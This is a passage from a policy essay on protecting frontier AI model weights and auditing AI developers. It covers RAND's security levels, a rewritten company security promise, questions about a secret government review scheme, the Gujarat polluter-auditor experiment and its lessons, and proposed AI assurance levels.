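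| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their routine operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Extreme isolation, and protections that companies can't yet buy ready-made |

The top two levels differ in how much a state wants the weights. RAND's researchers think that the leading nations can carry out SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, but that these nations reserve their full abilities for a handful of targets.

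The hardware limit at SL4 works because frontier models are so large. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and the hardware can send out only one megabyte per second, copying them out takes about 23 days, which gives the company time to notice.

RAND warns that its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company could install every measure on the SL3 list and still leave a gap that an insider could use. A promise based on these levels therefore needs an assessor who checks that the defences exist and tests whether they work.

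### The promise rewritten

An invented version for a company that keeps its weights secret might read:

> By 31 December 2027, the company will protect the weights of its unreleased frontier models to RAND's Security Level 3, or by other means that an independent assessor finds at least as strong. CAISI will appoint the assessor, who will test the protection every year, including by trying to steal a dummy set of weights. Within 90 days of each test, the company will publish the assessor's name, the systems tested and whether the protection met the level.

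Other companies would need different versions of the promise. Amazon could promise to protect its customers' weights in its data centres as well as its own weights. Nvidia could promise chips that keep weights protected while a model is running, which RAND's researchers consider necessary at SL4 and above. Meta would need to cover only the weights it had not decided to publish.

### What each addition costs the company

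A company that commits to a specific security level must spend money and accept some inconvenience. At SL3, fewer researchers can use the model weights directly, and those who can must work through restricted software. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity significantly more. The company also gives up the freedom to decide later what "appropriately secure" meant.

A company that promises to meet a standard by a set date may miss it because of delays it can't fully control. In 2024 SecurityWeek reported RAND's view that companies could not yet protect internet-connected models from the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures could take five years. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) concentrates on work that companies must plan years ahead, such as building facilities and buying hardware. For SL5, a government would do better to ask for dated steps,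 such as a finished building design, than for a single distant deadline.

The assessor's fee would be small for a large developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) loosely estimates that a basic audit of a frontier developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one $1 million or more. The company might worry more about outsiders learning where its defences are weak.

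Publishing the result could be the most expensive addition. A published failure might drive away customers, help someone suing the company, or encourage attackers. But a notice that the company "did not meet SL3" would be little help to a thief, because it doesn't reveal which defence failed. The 90 days also give the company some time to repair it.

If a company publishes a report with parts removed, an outsider can read the full version and say whether the cuts were reasonable. METR has done this for a developer's safety document.

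The rewritten promise costs a company less if it already has good security, so outsiders would learn more from seeing a company sign it than they did from the original.

### De Mooy's five questions for the government

In a testing scheme, the government's conduct needs checking too, but outsiders can't do that while the June 2026 framework stays secret. De Mooy argued that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer five questions about it:

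1. **Which models does it cover?** Officials should publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence, and how the NSA's director decides. A developer should be able to predict the answer before it finishes training a model.
2. **How long can a review last?** There should be a maximum period, after which the developer can release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power. Every review should end in a written decision to allow release, attach conditions, limit access, delay for a fixed period or restrict the model under a named law.
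3. **Who gets early access?** Officials should publish the criteria for choosing these organisations.
4. **How can a developer appeal?** It should receive the evidence and reasoning, with only narrow cuts for national security, and be able to appeal to a different authority. It should also know what would get a restriction lifted.
5. **What will the public learn?** Officials should publish yearly figures on the number of reviews, their length and their results, and announce any restriction promptly.

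The fourth question would have mattered most to Anthropic in June 2026. Under De Mooy's proposal, the order against Fable 5 would have come with specific reasons that the company could answer.

If models are released automatically after a deadline, a short-staffed agency might not finish reviewing a dangerous one in time. De Mooy would still let officials stop the release, but they would have to say which law allowed it and why.

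She also wanted consequences for officials who failed to report. They would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside an agency. If they kept failing to report, the scheme would lapse unless Congress renewed it.

### How a threshold can be public while the tests stay secret

Export controls already separate the licensing threshold from the assessment of danger behind it. A chip manufacturer can look up whether a processor is fast enough to need a licence without learning how officials assess the danger.

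De Mooy suggested a similar public screen for AI, based on computing power or capability. For example, officials could announce that any developer training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations needs to talk to the NSA. A developer planning to use three times that amount would know months ahead to allow time for a review. Officials would then use secret tests to decide whether the model was dangerous, and knowing the public number would not help anyone pass them. The June order keeps the final threshold secret, but officials could add a public screen before that threshold is applied.

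Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. De Mooy pointed out that a developer can arrange its training to stay just under a limit, and that better methods produce more capable models with the same computing power. A small amount of extra training can also give a finished model new skills. She therefore wanted officials to test for dangerous capabilities too, and to be able to update the criteria.

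A public capability test would catch some of the models that a computing limit misses, but a developer could train a model to score just below the test's threshold. Officials could reduce this problem by setting a low threshold that triggers only further testing.

### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

Under the rewritten promise, CAISI appoints the assessor, because an auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to please that client. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of how much this matters, conducted in the Indian state of Gujarat.

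Since 1996, factories in Gujarat, India, with high pollution potential had been required to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one would cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

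The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
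- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while independent checks found that 59% were. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better firms.

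The plants also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mainly because the dirtiest plants released less water pollution. That figure is partly due to a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when their readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance.

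The dirtiest plants risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants at least once.

Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for them at the same time, so the evidence for the payments is weaker than the evidence for the four changes together.

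### What carries over to AI audits

Rules on auditor independence may not be enough if the client still picks the auditor. Gujarat had certification, rotation and penalties for auditors, yet nearly a third of the readings were false. Under the 2026 accord, each AI company also hires its own auditor.

A central fund would be easy to copy. If each of the accord's six companies paid for a $1 million audit, and rechecking a fifth of the work added 20% to the cost, the total would be $7.2 million.

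Randomly assigning auditors to companies is harder because few organisations are qualified. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on testing the safety of frontier AI at specialised nonprofits and government-backed institutes. METR had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. If only three organisations could do the work, each might have to audit two competing companies and would learn secrets from both. Random assignment would still prevent a company from replacing an auditor for reporting bad news.

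AI security audits are also harder to recheck than pollution audits. In Gujarat, the second team measured the same pollutants in the same places and compared its readings with the auditor's. In a security audit, two competent teams could attack the same computer network and honestly get different results. Narrow checks, such as whether former employees still have access to the weights, would be easier to repeat, but every recheck exposes secret material to more people.

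Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical idea that might help, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. To test an AI audit, an oversight body could ask a company to create a fake employee account with access to dummy weights. If the auditor missed the account, that would be some evidence that the audit was poor.

The biggest difference is that the factories cleaned up under a regulator that could respond to an honest report by cutting off their electricity, while an auditor under the accord reports to the company's own board. Better audits would still tell directors more about the risks, but the experiment gives little reason to expect companies to change their behaviour if nobody can penalise them. Duflo and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

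### Proposals for independent AI audits in 2026

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. These are separate from RAND's levels, which describe how secure a company is, so a thorough audit could show with high confidence that a company's security is very poor.

| Assurance level | How the auditor works | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
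|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies largely on what the company says, over weeks or a few months | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Gathers direct evidence over months and checks that the tested model is the one in use | Long-running concealment or hidden training | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Has access to almost everything, with monitoring over several years | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
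| 4 | Uses checks designed to catch a determined, well-funded cheat | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and, soon, level 2 for the leading companies. Level 3 looks very difficult today, and level 4 looks impossible. The 2026 accord does not specify a level.

Eight organisations, including METR, RAND and Brundage's AVERI, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company they evaluate.

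Nobody yet has the power to discipline a careless AI auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, an article about a "giant loophole" in the accord, Desai (2026) asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and so has an interest in how the market develops.

Brundage and colleagues suggest an oversight body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The AI body would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. It might also have a second auditor repeat some of the work, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

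The researchers also want alternatives to companies paying their own auditors, such as an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator, or payment by insurers. An insurer has a good reason to want an accurate audit, because it pays if the company's defences fail. But the researchers found little evidence on how well these alternatives work and did not choose one. Many of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI and could benefit from more demand for audits.

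### Companies' objections and the replies

Audits carry a real risk, because every outsider with access gives a thief another way in. But keeping all outsiders away also leaves a company less secure. RAND makes outside reviews compulsory from SL2 and adds an elite outside team with access to designs and code at SL3, so a company that refuses them can't reach either level.

A company can reduce the risk of giving auditors access by having them work on its premises, use monitored devices and see only what they need. Anthropic and UK AISI have also tried software from OpenMined that protects both the company's model and the evaluator's tests. So far they have used it only on small systems not in commercial use.

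Companies also worry about trade secrets, as Google did when it signed the EU code. The worry is more serious for research ideas than for weights, because an auditor can remember a training method but not terabytes of weights. RAND notes that research ideas are often compact and easy to transfer, so they can leak in many ways.

However, someone checking whether a thief could steal the weights doesn't need to know much about how the company trained the model. For audits that do require this knowledge, companies could use a "clean team", as they do in mergers. The team sees confidential material but stays out of decisions in which it could use that material unfairly. A waiting period before auditors can join a rival would also help.

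The objection that audit methods are immature is harder to answer. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI auditing has no accepted, detailed criteria, so a company might pass with one auditor and fail with another. An audit can also go out of date within days if the company changes its model.

Promises to protect model weights are a sensible place to start, because ordinary security audits are well established, even if tests of AI-specific defences are not. Auditors can also state how confident they are in a result and when it expires. For example, a pass might apply to only one data centre and lapse if the company moved the weights.

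Auditing methods are immature, but this is a better reason to limit what a company gains by passing an audit than to have no audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.
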